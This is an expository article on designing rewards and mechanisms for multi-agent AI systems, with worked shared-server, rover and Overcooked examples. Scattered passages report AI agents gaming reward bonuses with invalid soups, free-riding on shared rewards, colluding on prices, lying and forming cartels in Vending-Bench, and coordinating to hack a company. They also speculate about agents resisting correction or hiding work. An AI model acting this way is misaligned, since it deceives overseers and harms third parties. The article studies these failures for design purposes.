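# Designing incentive-driven multi-agent AI systems whose collective behaviour cannot be fully predicted

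## Agents, incentives and emergent behaviour

A multi-agent system is an environment in which several decision-making programs act at once, each pursuing its own goal or one it shares with the others. Examples include robots that fetch goods in a warehouse and trading programs in an electronic market. The designer can choose how actions are rewarded, which actions are allowed and what each program can observe. The programs then adapt to one another, and this adaptation produces the system's collective behaviour. Incentive design is the attempt to choose rewards and rules that lead the system to behave well, even though nobody can predict exactly what the programs will do together.

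Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about its environment and chooses actions to reach a goal. An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Its reward is the number it is trained or paid to increase. An LLM agent is built on a large language model and usually gets its goal in words. The collective objective is the measure of the whole system's outcome that the designer wants to be high. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole system that nobody programmed any single agent to produce.

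### Ten agents and a shared server

Suppose ten agents each run one job per round. An agent can send its job to a shared server, where the wait is k/10 hours when k agents use it, or to a private server, where the wait is always 1 hour. Each agent's reward is the negative of its own wait, and the collective objective is the negative of the total wait. With k agents on the shared server, the total wait is k²/10 + (10 − k) hours.

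| Agents on the shared server (k) | Wait there (hours) | Total wait of all ten (hours) | Time one more agent saves by joining (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | none left to join |

The total wait is lowest, at 7.5 hours, when five agents use the shared server. This arrangement does not last if each agent considers only its own wait. A sixth agent that switches to the shared server cuts its own wait from 1 hour to 0.6, but it adds 0.1 hours to the wait of each of the five already there, so the total rises by 0.1 hours. The seventh, eighth and ninth agents also save time by switching. The tenth waits an hour either way. If it switches too, all ten wait an hour each, as long as they would without the shared server.

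Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. It is an equilibrium for all ten agents to use the shared server, or for any nine of them to do so. The example needs a rule for ties because, once nine agents are on the server, the tenth does equally well whether or not it joins.

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost, here 10/7.5, or 4/3. An upper bound on this ratio applies to every equilibrium, so the designer need not predict which one the agents will reach. The lecture slides *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* credit the measure to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999, and trace the choice between a route that slows with traffic and one with a fixed delay to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Tardos's *Learning and Games* uses an example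 with 100 travellers and roads of the same two kinds, where some take x/100 hours when x travellers use them and others always take an hour.

An equilibrium guarantees less than the term may suggest. Albrecht and colleagues point out that it need not give the agents the best rewards they could have, as the lost 2.5 hours illustrate. A game may also have several equilibria, with different rewards for different agents. The server example has eleven, even counting only those in which each agent sticks to one server, and ten of these each leave a different agent with the longest wait. In games that unfold over many moves, an equilibrium may not specify what the agents do after a disturbance moves them off its path.

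### What the designer sets and what learning settles

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by four elements of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. A designer can act on each without dictating the result. In the server example, the payoffs are the waits, and the rules limit each agent to one job and two servers. Information includes whether an agent sees the current queue or only last round's. Learning determines the rest, including which server each agent comes to use and how quickly it changes its choice.

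The number of agents is a design choice that affects how much waiting selfish behaviour adds. With five agents, all of them use the shared server and wait 2.5 hours in total, which is also the optimum. With twenty, the worst equilibrium has ten agents on the shared server and a total wait of 20 hours, against an optimum of 17.5. Selfish behaviour therefore adds nothing to the optimal total for five agents, a third for ten and a seventh for twenty.

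Variety matters because agents that react alike can overshoot together. Suppose all twenty agents start on the shared server, and each moves every round to whichever server was quicker in the previous round. They each wait 2 hours, so they all move to private servers. That leaves the shared server empty, so they all return. Their total wait swings between 40 and 20 hours and averages 30, which is 50% more than in the worst equilibrium. If ten of the twenty always stayed on private servers, the other ten would never wait more than an hour on the shared one, and the swings would stop. A system's learning dynamics are the path its agents' policies follow as all the agents adapt to one another. Albrecht and colleagues describe the difficulty behind the swings as a moving-target problem, in which each agent adapts to policies that are changing in response.

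The standard model for agents that act and learn over time is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The environment is in one of a set of states. At each step, every agent observes the state and uses its policy to pick an action. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the system reached the current one. Each agent also receives a reward that may depend on every agent's action. These steps repeat until the game reaches a final state or runs out of time, though in some versions it continues forever. The server example is the simplest case, with a single state. If unfinished jobs stayed in the queue, the queue's length would become the state, and one round's choices would change the next round's waits. In a common extension, each agent sees only part of the state.

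Two further terms describe agents that keep adapting and may never settle. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done if it had always taken the single action that turned out best. In the swinging population of twenty, each agent waits 1.5 hours a round on average and would have waited 1 hour by always using its private server, so its regret is half an hour a round. The comparison holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so, as Albrecht and colleagues caution, it does not show what would have happened if the others had adapted in turn.

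A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have gained by committing to one fixed action. If the ten agents draw lots each round to decide which one stays off the shared server, each waits 0.91 hours on average. An agent that ignored the lots and always used the shared server would also average 0.91 hours, so the pattern qualifies. A rota that keeps five agents off at a time cuts the average wait to 0.75 hours, but it does not qualify, because an agent that ignored it and always used the shared server would wait only 0.55 hours on average. The concept matters for learning because, when every agent's average regret falls to zero, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, whether or not the agents' behaviour ever settles.

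### Who trains the agents and who owns them

How many of these choices a designer has depends on who owns the agents. At one extreme, a single owner trains all of them together. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots, each controlled by its own agent. The owner can reward a robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all hundred whenever any robot completes one. Training can pool all the agents' observations, even if each trained policy must later act on local information. With one central controller instead, the number of possible combinations of actions grows quickly. Three robots with six actions each give it 216 to choose from at every step, and some robots work where no central controller can reach them. In this setting, the main difficulty is working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward.

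LLM agents that receive their goals in words are harder to classify. The designer writes an instruction, but the model's response depends on training that someone else may have done. The possible actions are also much harder to list than a choice between two servers because, as Hao and colleagues note, they include anything an agent might write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes systems in which the designer assigns every agent a role and a protocol from open-ended systems without assigned roles. The question for the first kind is how well the team performs its task, while for the second it is what structure emerges from local interactions.

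Whether incentives apply to LLM agents at all is disputed. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a position paper on social simulation, grants that conventions form and cascades spread in populations of language models. But it argues that the models are "disinterested" because they have nothing at stake, whereas cooperation and defection require agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group. If so, an LLM agent told to minimise its wait might leave the shared server alone for reasons that a table of payoffs would not show. The argument is strongest for simulations of human society. It is weaker where an owner retrains or replaces agents according to what they earn, because selection then favours behaviour that earns more, even if the model itself has nothing at stake. Instructions can also substitute for interests, at least partly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour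 of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) prompts each model to write strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, to bring out the tension between individual and group incentives. The safe course for a designer is to measure how closely an agent's behaviour follows its stated goal.

The designer has least control when the agents belong to other people. The same study describes a case similar to the server example, in which many AI assistants share a rate-limited programming interface. Each assistant works for a different user and affects the others only through the load it adds. Users can't approve each decision quickly enough, so they give their assistants general instructions and let them run. The study also recounts a similar failure that has already happened, in which crawlers competing for training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them down. Hammond,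 Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that rewriting the agents' objectives or requiring a common learning algorithm is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested parties build the agents.

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting, or obeying the rules, is each agent's best choice. Earlier work has already paired such rules with learning programs. Bohte and La Poutré's *Emergent Intelligence in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* describes a freight market in which a software agent in each truck bids for loads in repeated auctions. As the agents learned to anticipate future loads for their own profit, the market became more efficient and transport became cheaper, though the account gives no figures for the saving. Ownership and training can also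 combine in different ways. An LLM agent may belong to a stranger, and a single owner may run agents that someone else trained.

### What "cannot be fully predicted" may mean

People can mean different things when they call a system unpredictable, and the Game of Life helps to separate these meanings. The mathematician John Conway's game runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses the game to define a modest kind of emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation. Bedau's best example is the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells that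 churns and throws off debris. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

On this definition, the rules determine everything the system does, so nothing mysterious happens at the level of the whole. Someone can predict the system's behaviour completely by running it, but this takes as many steps as the behaviour itself and so may not count as prediction. Open systems are harder to predict in practice because a simulation needs every outside influence as an input. For a population of trained agents, that would include every future job and user request.

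Bedau concedes that he has no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation, and relies on empirical support for the claim. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the definition is too broad and adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the full record can capture them. This condition suits designers, because a total wait or a typical queue length is useful precisely when it summarises a lot of detail. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. This looser test is less useful to a designer, since what is unexpected to one engineer may be obvious to another.

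Some questions about a system's behaviour have no general method of solution, however fast computers become. The Game of Life can simulate a universal computer, so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise. The question can still be answered for particular patterns.

Yet a system that cannot be predicted in detail may still be regular on average. Bedau notes that counting how often random starting patterns soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, gives a stable probability. The ten agents show the same kind of regularity if each tosses a fair coin to choose a server. Nobody can predict which server each agent will choose, and exactly five choose the shared server in only about a quarter of rounds, but the total wait averages 7.75 hours over many rounds.

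It may be possible to predict averages of this kind for LLM agents, because researchers can measure how an individual agent responds to its neighbours, which they can rarely do with people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses such measurements to predict information cascades, in which a choice spreads through a network, and compares the predictions with full simulations. It also cites earlier experiments in which LLM agents followed a given majority less strongly as the group grew. A response measured in a group of ten may therefore not hold in a group of a thousand.

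### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Designers need to define what counts as failure, because unpredictable behaviour is not a failure in itself. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the designer wants the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives align. They treat failures caused by incompetence or security holes separately, since those can occur whatever the agents' incentives.

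Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together. If all ten agents in the server example received the total wait as their common reward, their interests would no longer conflict, but there would still be 252 ways to choose which five use the shared server, and the agents would all have to choose the same one. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in simulated driving. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on a convention of pulling left, which they ascribe to India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experiment deliberately paired conflicting conventions, the results show how badly two conventions that work separately can combine, but are little guide to how often such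 conflicts will occur.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be improved for some without making anyone worse off. The ten agents on the shared server meet this definition, because moving five of them to private servers would halve the wait for the five who stay without lengthening it for the five who move. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old, but Hammond and colleagues do not expect general progress to solve the problem. They argue that better communication should reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' objectives.

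Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of the designer or of third parties. It requires neither an explicit agreement nor intent by the programmers, since a pricing program may learn that it profits when a rival refrains from undercutting it. The leading real-world case comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Economists inferred collusion from these margins and did not observe the programs learning to collude, so the evidence is indirect.

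## Dividing reward among agents that are trained together

An owner who trains every agent in a system can choose the reward each agent receives after each round. An individual reward measures only the agent's own result, such as how long it waited. A team reward gives every agent the value of the collective objective. A difference reward gives each agent that value minus what the value would have been without that agent.

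### Two tests for a reward

Wolpert and Tumer judge a reward by two tests, which they first set out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) and used again in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002). A reward is aligned if a change in one agent's behaviour, with the other agents' behaviour unchanged, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the collective objective. A reward is learnable if the agent can detect how its own actions affect that reward.

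Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, measure the learnability of an agent's reward by dividing its sensitivity to the agent's own action by its sensitivity to all the other agents' actions. They use the analogy of paying employees in stock options. The options align employees' interests with the company's, but in a large company, employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

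Individual rewards are usually easy to learn from, but they may not be aligned with the collective objective, even when that objective is their sum. In the server example, the ten waits add up to the total wait, yet the sixth agent to join the shared server shortens its own wait and lengthens the total. A team reward is aligned by definition, but it is harder to learn from because it also depends on every other agent's behaviour.

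Wolpert and Tumer's answer was the difference reward, which they called the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. Agent i receives

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the collective objective, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same record with agent i taken out. Agent i's action has no influence on the second term, so any change in its action changes D_i and G by the same amount. This makes the reward aligned. The subtraction also cancels much of what the other agents contribute to G, which makes the reward easier to learn from. The same quantity appears in game theory as a marginal-contribution payoff, for which, as Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, note, some classes of games have worst-case bounds.

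### Difference rewards on the shared server

Suppose k of the other nine agents use the shared server. Without the tenth agent, the total wait is k²/10 + (9 − k) hours. If the tenth agent joins them, the total becomes (k + 1)²/10 + (9 − k), which is (2k + 1)/10 hours more. If it uses its private server instead, it adds 1 hour. Its difference reward is therefore −(2k + 1)/10 on the shared server and −1 on the private one. The (2k + 1)/10 hours include its own wait of (k + 1)/10 and k/10 of extra delay for the agents already there, which an individual reward leaves out.

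| Others on the shared server (k) | Own wait after joining (hours) | Hours that joining adds to the total | Choice with an individual reward | Choice with a difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | join | join |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | join | join |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | join | stay private |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | join | stay private |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | either | stay private |

The fifth agent joins the shared server because 0.9 hours is less than 1, and the sixth stays away. Every equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one server therefore has exactly five agents on the shared server and a total wait of 7.5 hours, the lowest possible. Having every agent toss a fair coin is also an equilibrium, and its average total wait is only slightly longer.

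A team reward has the same equilibria, but agents find them harder to learn. Suppose three agents are on the shared server, and a fourth joins in the same round that two of the three happen to leave. The total wait rises from 7.9 to 8.4 hours, so the team reward falls by 0.5 and penalises the fourth agent for a good move. Its difference reward rises from −1 to −0.3, because only one other agent is now on the shared server. Such coincidences average out over many rounds, but this takes longer with more agents.

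Difference rewards do not determine which five agents use the shared server, and they do not prevent overshooting. If the agents switch one at a time, every switch that raises an agent's reward lowers the total wait by the same amount, so the switching must end, with five agents on the shared server. If all ten react at once to the previous round, they all join the shared server when it was empty, since one agent joining would add only 0.1 hours, and all leave after it fills, since each is adding 1.9 hours. The total wait is then 10 hours in every round, even though each agent's reward is aligned.

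Even without such swings, an aligned reward may not lead the agents to the best outcome. Tumer and Agogino point out that the equilibria are only local maxima of the collective objective, so two agents might improve the outcome by changing their behaviour together even though no agent can improve it alone.

### Evidence from larger systems

Tumer and Agogino tested these rewards on simulated rovers that collect tokens of different values from a grid. Each token can be collected only once. In a test with 40 rovers and the most valuable tokens in one corner, rovers with individual rewards all headed for that corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Team rewards gave slightly better results, but the rovers learned slowly. Difference rewards did far better, and the best version came close to the optimum. That version calculated a rover's reward by replacing its move with an average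 of its possible moves instead of removing the rover. As the number of rovers rose towards 100, results with team rewards got worse quickly, while those with difference rewards changed little.

Suppose two rovers can collect two tokens, one worth 10 and the other worth 5. With individual rewards, both rovers can end up going for the larger token, for a total of 10. Difference rewards can raise the total to 15, because a rover earns nothing overall for taking a token that its partner would have collected a step later, so it does better by collecting the other one.

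Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ranking in a task where a hundred agents choose among five sections of a beach, each of which is best with seven visitors. Individual rewards gave the worst result, team rewards a better one and difference rewards the best. The optimum puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, where no agent with an individual reward would choose to stay.

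The same study contains a counterexample, in which four agents had to observe four points of interest near the corners of a grid. Individual rewards worked as well as difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid, and significantly better on a 100-by-100 grid where 5% of moves failed. The agents seldom got in one another's way in this task, so a clear signal helped them more than exact alignment did.

Difference rewards are harder to calculate when actions have lasting effects. Wolpert and Tumer's definition removes every later state that the agent's action influenced and recalculates the objective from the rest of the record. The designer does not have to simulate how the system would have developed without the agent, but does have to know what the agent affected. In their experiments on routing data through a network, they estimated those effects roughly, so the rewards were only approximately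 aligned. Even so, costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each router instead chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets, despite having better information about the load.

### Bonuses that preserve the equilibria

Agents may also fail to learn because they are rewarded only after a long series of actions that must all go right. Designers often add bonuses for steps that should lead to success, a practice known as reward shaping, but a badly chosen bonus gives the agent a new goal. Devlin and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for staying balanced and learned to ride in circles instead of heading for its destination.

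Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for single agents in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the system moves from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. An agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over a whole run, every intermediate potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No later choice can change that term, so the bonuses leave the ranking of the agent's policies as it was. In runs that end, this also requires the final state to have a potential of zero.

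*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that the result also holds for multiple agents. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, shaping changes the value of all of an agent's policies by the same constant, so its best response stays the same. The bonuses therefore leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that bonuses of any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

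The agents may still learn a different equilibrium, because the bonuses influence which actions they explore. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, where the pair earns 10 if both then choose the same action and loses 10 if they do not. Without shaping, pairs learned the best outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured matching actions raised this to 100%, and potentials that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0%. The pairs shaped towards mismatching settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium, and never on mismatched actions, which are not an equilibrium. But agents did settle on mismatched actions when the researchers gave fixed bonuses that were not potential-based, with the largest bonus for mismatching.

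Since potential-based shaping keeps every equilibrium, it cannot fix a misaligned reward. The server example has only one state, so the bonus would be the same whichever server an agent chose, and agents with individual rewards would still crowd the shared server. To limit that server to five agents, the designer has to change the game.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the distinction with the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Giving each player the sum of both rewards creates a different game, in which each receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does,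 so the equilibrium changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Designers can use shaping and difference rewards together. Devlin and colleagues found that agents with both converged 23.8 times faster in the beach task than agents with difference rewards alone, and their final result on the large grid was 196% better. However, a potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections of the beach made the final result worse. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for training embodied agents, turns estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials, so the estimates can change during training without altering the equilibria.

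### Who receives the bonus

In practice, most bonuses are given for specific events and carry no such guarantee. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) show how much can depend on which agent receives the bonus. They used Overcooked, a simulation in which two chefs cook soup. In one layout, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients across for the other to put in the pot. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. The simulator also has built-in bonuses, which it gives to the chef who performs the action: 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

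Urgun and Gungor changed only who received the bonuses, and kept the learning program, the length of training and the size of the bonuses the same. When the two chefs shared the bonuses equally, the average return over five training runs was 65.6. When the chef that acted received all of the bonuses, the average was 0.4. With no bonuses, it was zero.

A second comparison used a reward that a language model had revised, in which placing an ingredient earned 4.5 for the cook and 1.5 for the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook left the total unchanged, but the average return dropped by 67.7 points, again to 0.4, and it fell in every run. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier stopped supplying ingredients once it earned no share of the reward.

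The language model revised the reward using measurements of which actions each version favoured. These showed that the built-in bonuses gave a reward of 5 for picking up a soup, even a worthless one. Agents trained on those bonuses had exploited this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid, and 386 contained a single onion. Penalising invalid soups alone gave a return of zero in a development run. The return rose to 110.7 when the model also added shared credit for placing ingredients and a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. A version that also credited the supplier for valid soups reached 128.7.

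In fresh training runs, the revised reward averaged 87.2, against 65.6 for equal sharing of the original bonuses, but with only five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3. The evidence that the division of credit matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the language model improved on a sensible manual reward. The finding applies only to learning programs that keep each agent's reward separate, because the division makes no difference if a program trains every agent on the sum of the rewards.

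### Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate

Earlier researchers tried to produce cooperation by making an agent's reward depend on what others earn. Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), penalised agents for earning less than others and, separately, for earning more. This improved cooperation in simulated commons problems, including one where some agents had to clean a river before apples would grow.

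But equal outcomes can be inefficient. If all ten agents in the server example use the shared server, each waits an hour. An agent that left would still wait an hour, while the other nine would wait only 0.9 hours, so a penalty for doing worse than others would keep the agents at the worst equilibrium.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues let agents reward one another. Each agent learned how much to give the others by estimating how its rewards would change what they learned. In several simulated games, the agents often found a nearly optimal division of labour. This approach leaves part of the incentive design to the agents, so the designer has to predict the incentives too.

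OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of agents developing strategies their designers did not foresee. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues rewarded a team of hiders for staying out of sight and a team of seekers for finding them. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes and ramps in the arena. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders in turn learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it.

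Each team's progress changed the problem for the other, so the teams kept developing new strategies. Dividing the credit differently within a team would not have prevented the box riding, because all the seekers already shared one reward and riding boxes helped them earn it.

### What each reward invites in language-model training

Designers face the same choice when they train several language models to work together. Many use a team reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several methods that give the team's final reward to every agent and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

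Experimental evidence suggests that agents trained on a shared reward can stop contributing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other works through the steps. They measured each agent's influence by hiding its text from the next step and checking how much the output changed. After training on a shared final reward, the second agent had much less influence, and it often copied the planner's text or left its turn blank. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 after training. This is a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is better evidence than the drop in score.

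The training formula contributed to the laziness along with the shared reward. It divided the learning signal by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges. Removing that division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

Training agents to work together may also make them too ready to follow one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrating agent played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Anderson connects such training with an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack another company. OpenAI's diagnosis is reported second-hand and does not come from a controlled comparison.

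Both theory and experiment support contribution-based rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyse systems in which several models propose answers and a router selects one. Suppose the router picks the first model's answer 80% of the time, and both models are right. The system would still answer correctly without the first model, so that model's contribution is zero, but a rule that rewards only the selected model would give it 0.8 on average. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this winner-take-all rule trains a model to win selection even at its rivals' expense. Team rewards and suitable contribution rewards both train models in the right direction on average, and differ only in how noisy they are.

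In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments on school mathematics problems, nine models learned faster with a contribution reward than with a shared one, and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three models, the choice of reward made no clear difference. This fits the rover experiments, in which team rewards became less effective as the group grew. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested a similar reward on pairs of models, comparing each pair's result with the result when one model was absent. The reward often helped, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

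Agents' contributions, measured by how much reward the team would lose without each one, need not add up to the team's total reward. If a planner and a solver earn 1 together and nothing alone, removing either loses everything, so each has a contribution of 1 and the total is 2. The Shapley value makes the shares add up by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled, which gives each of the two a half. Having shares that add up matters when a designer is dividing a fixed sum of money, but it matters less in training, where the reward is only a learning signal.

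Anderson expects contribution-based training to invite free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide work so that others cannot use it, but this is conjecture because he offers no experiment. The risk probably depends on how the designer estimates contributions. If a grader reads the transcript and judges who did the most, an agent can gain by impressing the grader. Claims of credit make no difference if the designer instead reruns the task without the agent, but reruns may reward an agent for withholding information from its teammates, which can make it look indispensable. The proof that difference rewards are aligned does not cover this case, because it assumes that an agent cannot affect how the others would do without it.

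Hide-and-seek is good evidence that competitive rewards can produce strategies nobody planned. There is less evidence from language models, though Anderson reports Anthropic's finding that lying and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, disappeared once the company removed its training for business and for resisting hostile agents. He also worries that pressure to resist exploitation could make agents more likely to keep their goals and harder to correct, but this is conjecture.

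### Choosing a reward

Before training anything, a designer can often test whether agents' rewards align with the collective objective by listing actions that would harm it and calculating what an agent would earn from each. This test would have exposed the sixth agent's gain from joining the shared server and the bonus for worthless soup. The best reward scheme to start with depends on how much the agents affect one another and how soon they see results.

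| Situation | Reward to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seldom get in one another's way | Individual | Whether results get worse when all the agents run at once |
| A few agents share one task | Team | Whether the score drops when any one agent is absent |
| Many agents use the same limited resource | Difference | Whether agents that adapt at the same time overshoot |
| The reward is aligned but comes late | The same reward plus potential-based bonuses | Whether repeated runs reach a good equilibrium |
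| Only bonuses for particular events are practical | A share for every agent whose work made the event possible | Whether agents can earn the bonus without completing the task |
| Rivalry is part of the task | Competitive | Whether agents exploit flaws in the environment or the rules |

The choice between a team reward and a difference reward may depend on how much computation each needs. On the shared server, a formula gives every agent's difference reward at once. Without a formula, ten agents may need ten extra evaluations per round, and for language models each evaluation can mean running the whole task again. Ben-Gal and Tong avoid these extra evaluations in router systems by estimating contributions from answers the models have already produced. Where no such shortcut exists and the group is small, a team reward with a regular check for idle agents is probably a better use of the same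 computation.

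## Setting rules and payments for agents that others control

A designer who does not train the agents cannot rewrite their reward functions, but can charge them, pay them or limit what they may do. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, starts with the outcome a designer wants and works backwards to the rules under which self-interested agents would produce it.

### A toll on the shared server

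Suppose the operator of the shared server charges for each job, and every agent treats the charge as equivalent to 0.45 hours of waiting. If four other agents are using the server, joining them is equivalent to waiting 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 hours, so an agent joins rather than wait 1 hour for its private server. If five others are using it, joining is equivalent to waiting 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 hours, so the agent stays away. Five is therefore the only stable number of users, and the total wait is 7.5 hours, the lowest possible.

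Any toll between 0.4 and 0.5 hours works equally well. The fifth user delays the four others by 0.4 hours in total, and a sixth would delay the five others by 0.5. The toll charges each user for roughly the delay that user causes, as a difference reward does in training.

The toll raises money worth 2.25 hours per round. If the operator keeps it, the agents' waits and tolls total 9.75 hours, only slightly less than the 10 hours they would wait if the server had no toll and all of them used it. The operator can return the money in equal shares, but each agent then gets back a tenth of what it pays. This cuts the effective toll to 0.405 hours, which is just enough to keep the sixth agent away.

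To set the toll, the operator has to know what an hour is worth to the agents. If they value it twice as highly as the operator assumed, the toll deters them only as much as one of 0.225 hours would. Seven agents then use the server, and the total wait rises to 7.9 hours. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) includes among its aims a unique equilibrium, payments that sum to zero there, and stability while the agents learn. The refunded toll achieves only the zero sum, because it leaves open which five agents use the server and, like a difference reward, does not prevent overshooting. An operator can search for better taxes by simulation, but someone still has to supply the agents' values.

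### Getting honest reports

An agent that is asked what it would pay has a reason to lie if its answer affects its bill. The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes that reason because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three agents want one computing slot, which is worth 10 to the first, 7 to the second and 4 to the third. If all bid honestly, the first wins, pays the second-highest bid of 7 and gains 3. It would get the same result by bidding 12, but would lose the slot by bidding 6. The second agent could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding honestly is its best choice whatever the others bid.

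The winner pays 7, which is also the value the others lose because of its presence, since the second agent would otherwise have had the slot. The winner's gain of 3 is the total value with it present, 10, minus the total without it, 7. This gain is its difference reward, which it receives through the price the auction sets.

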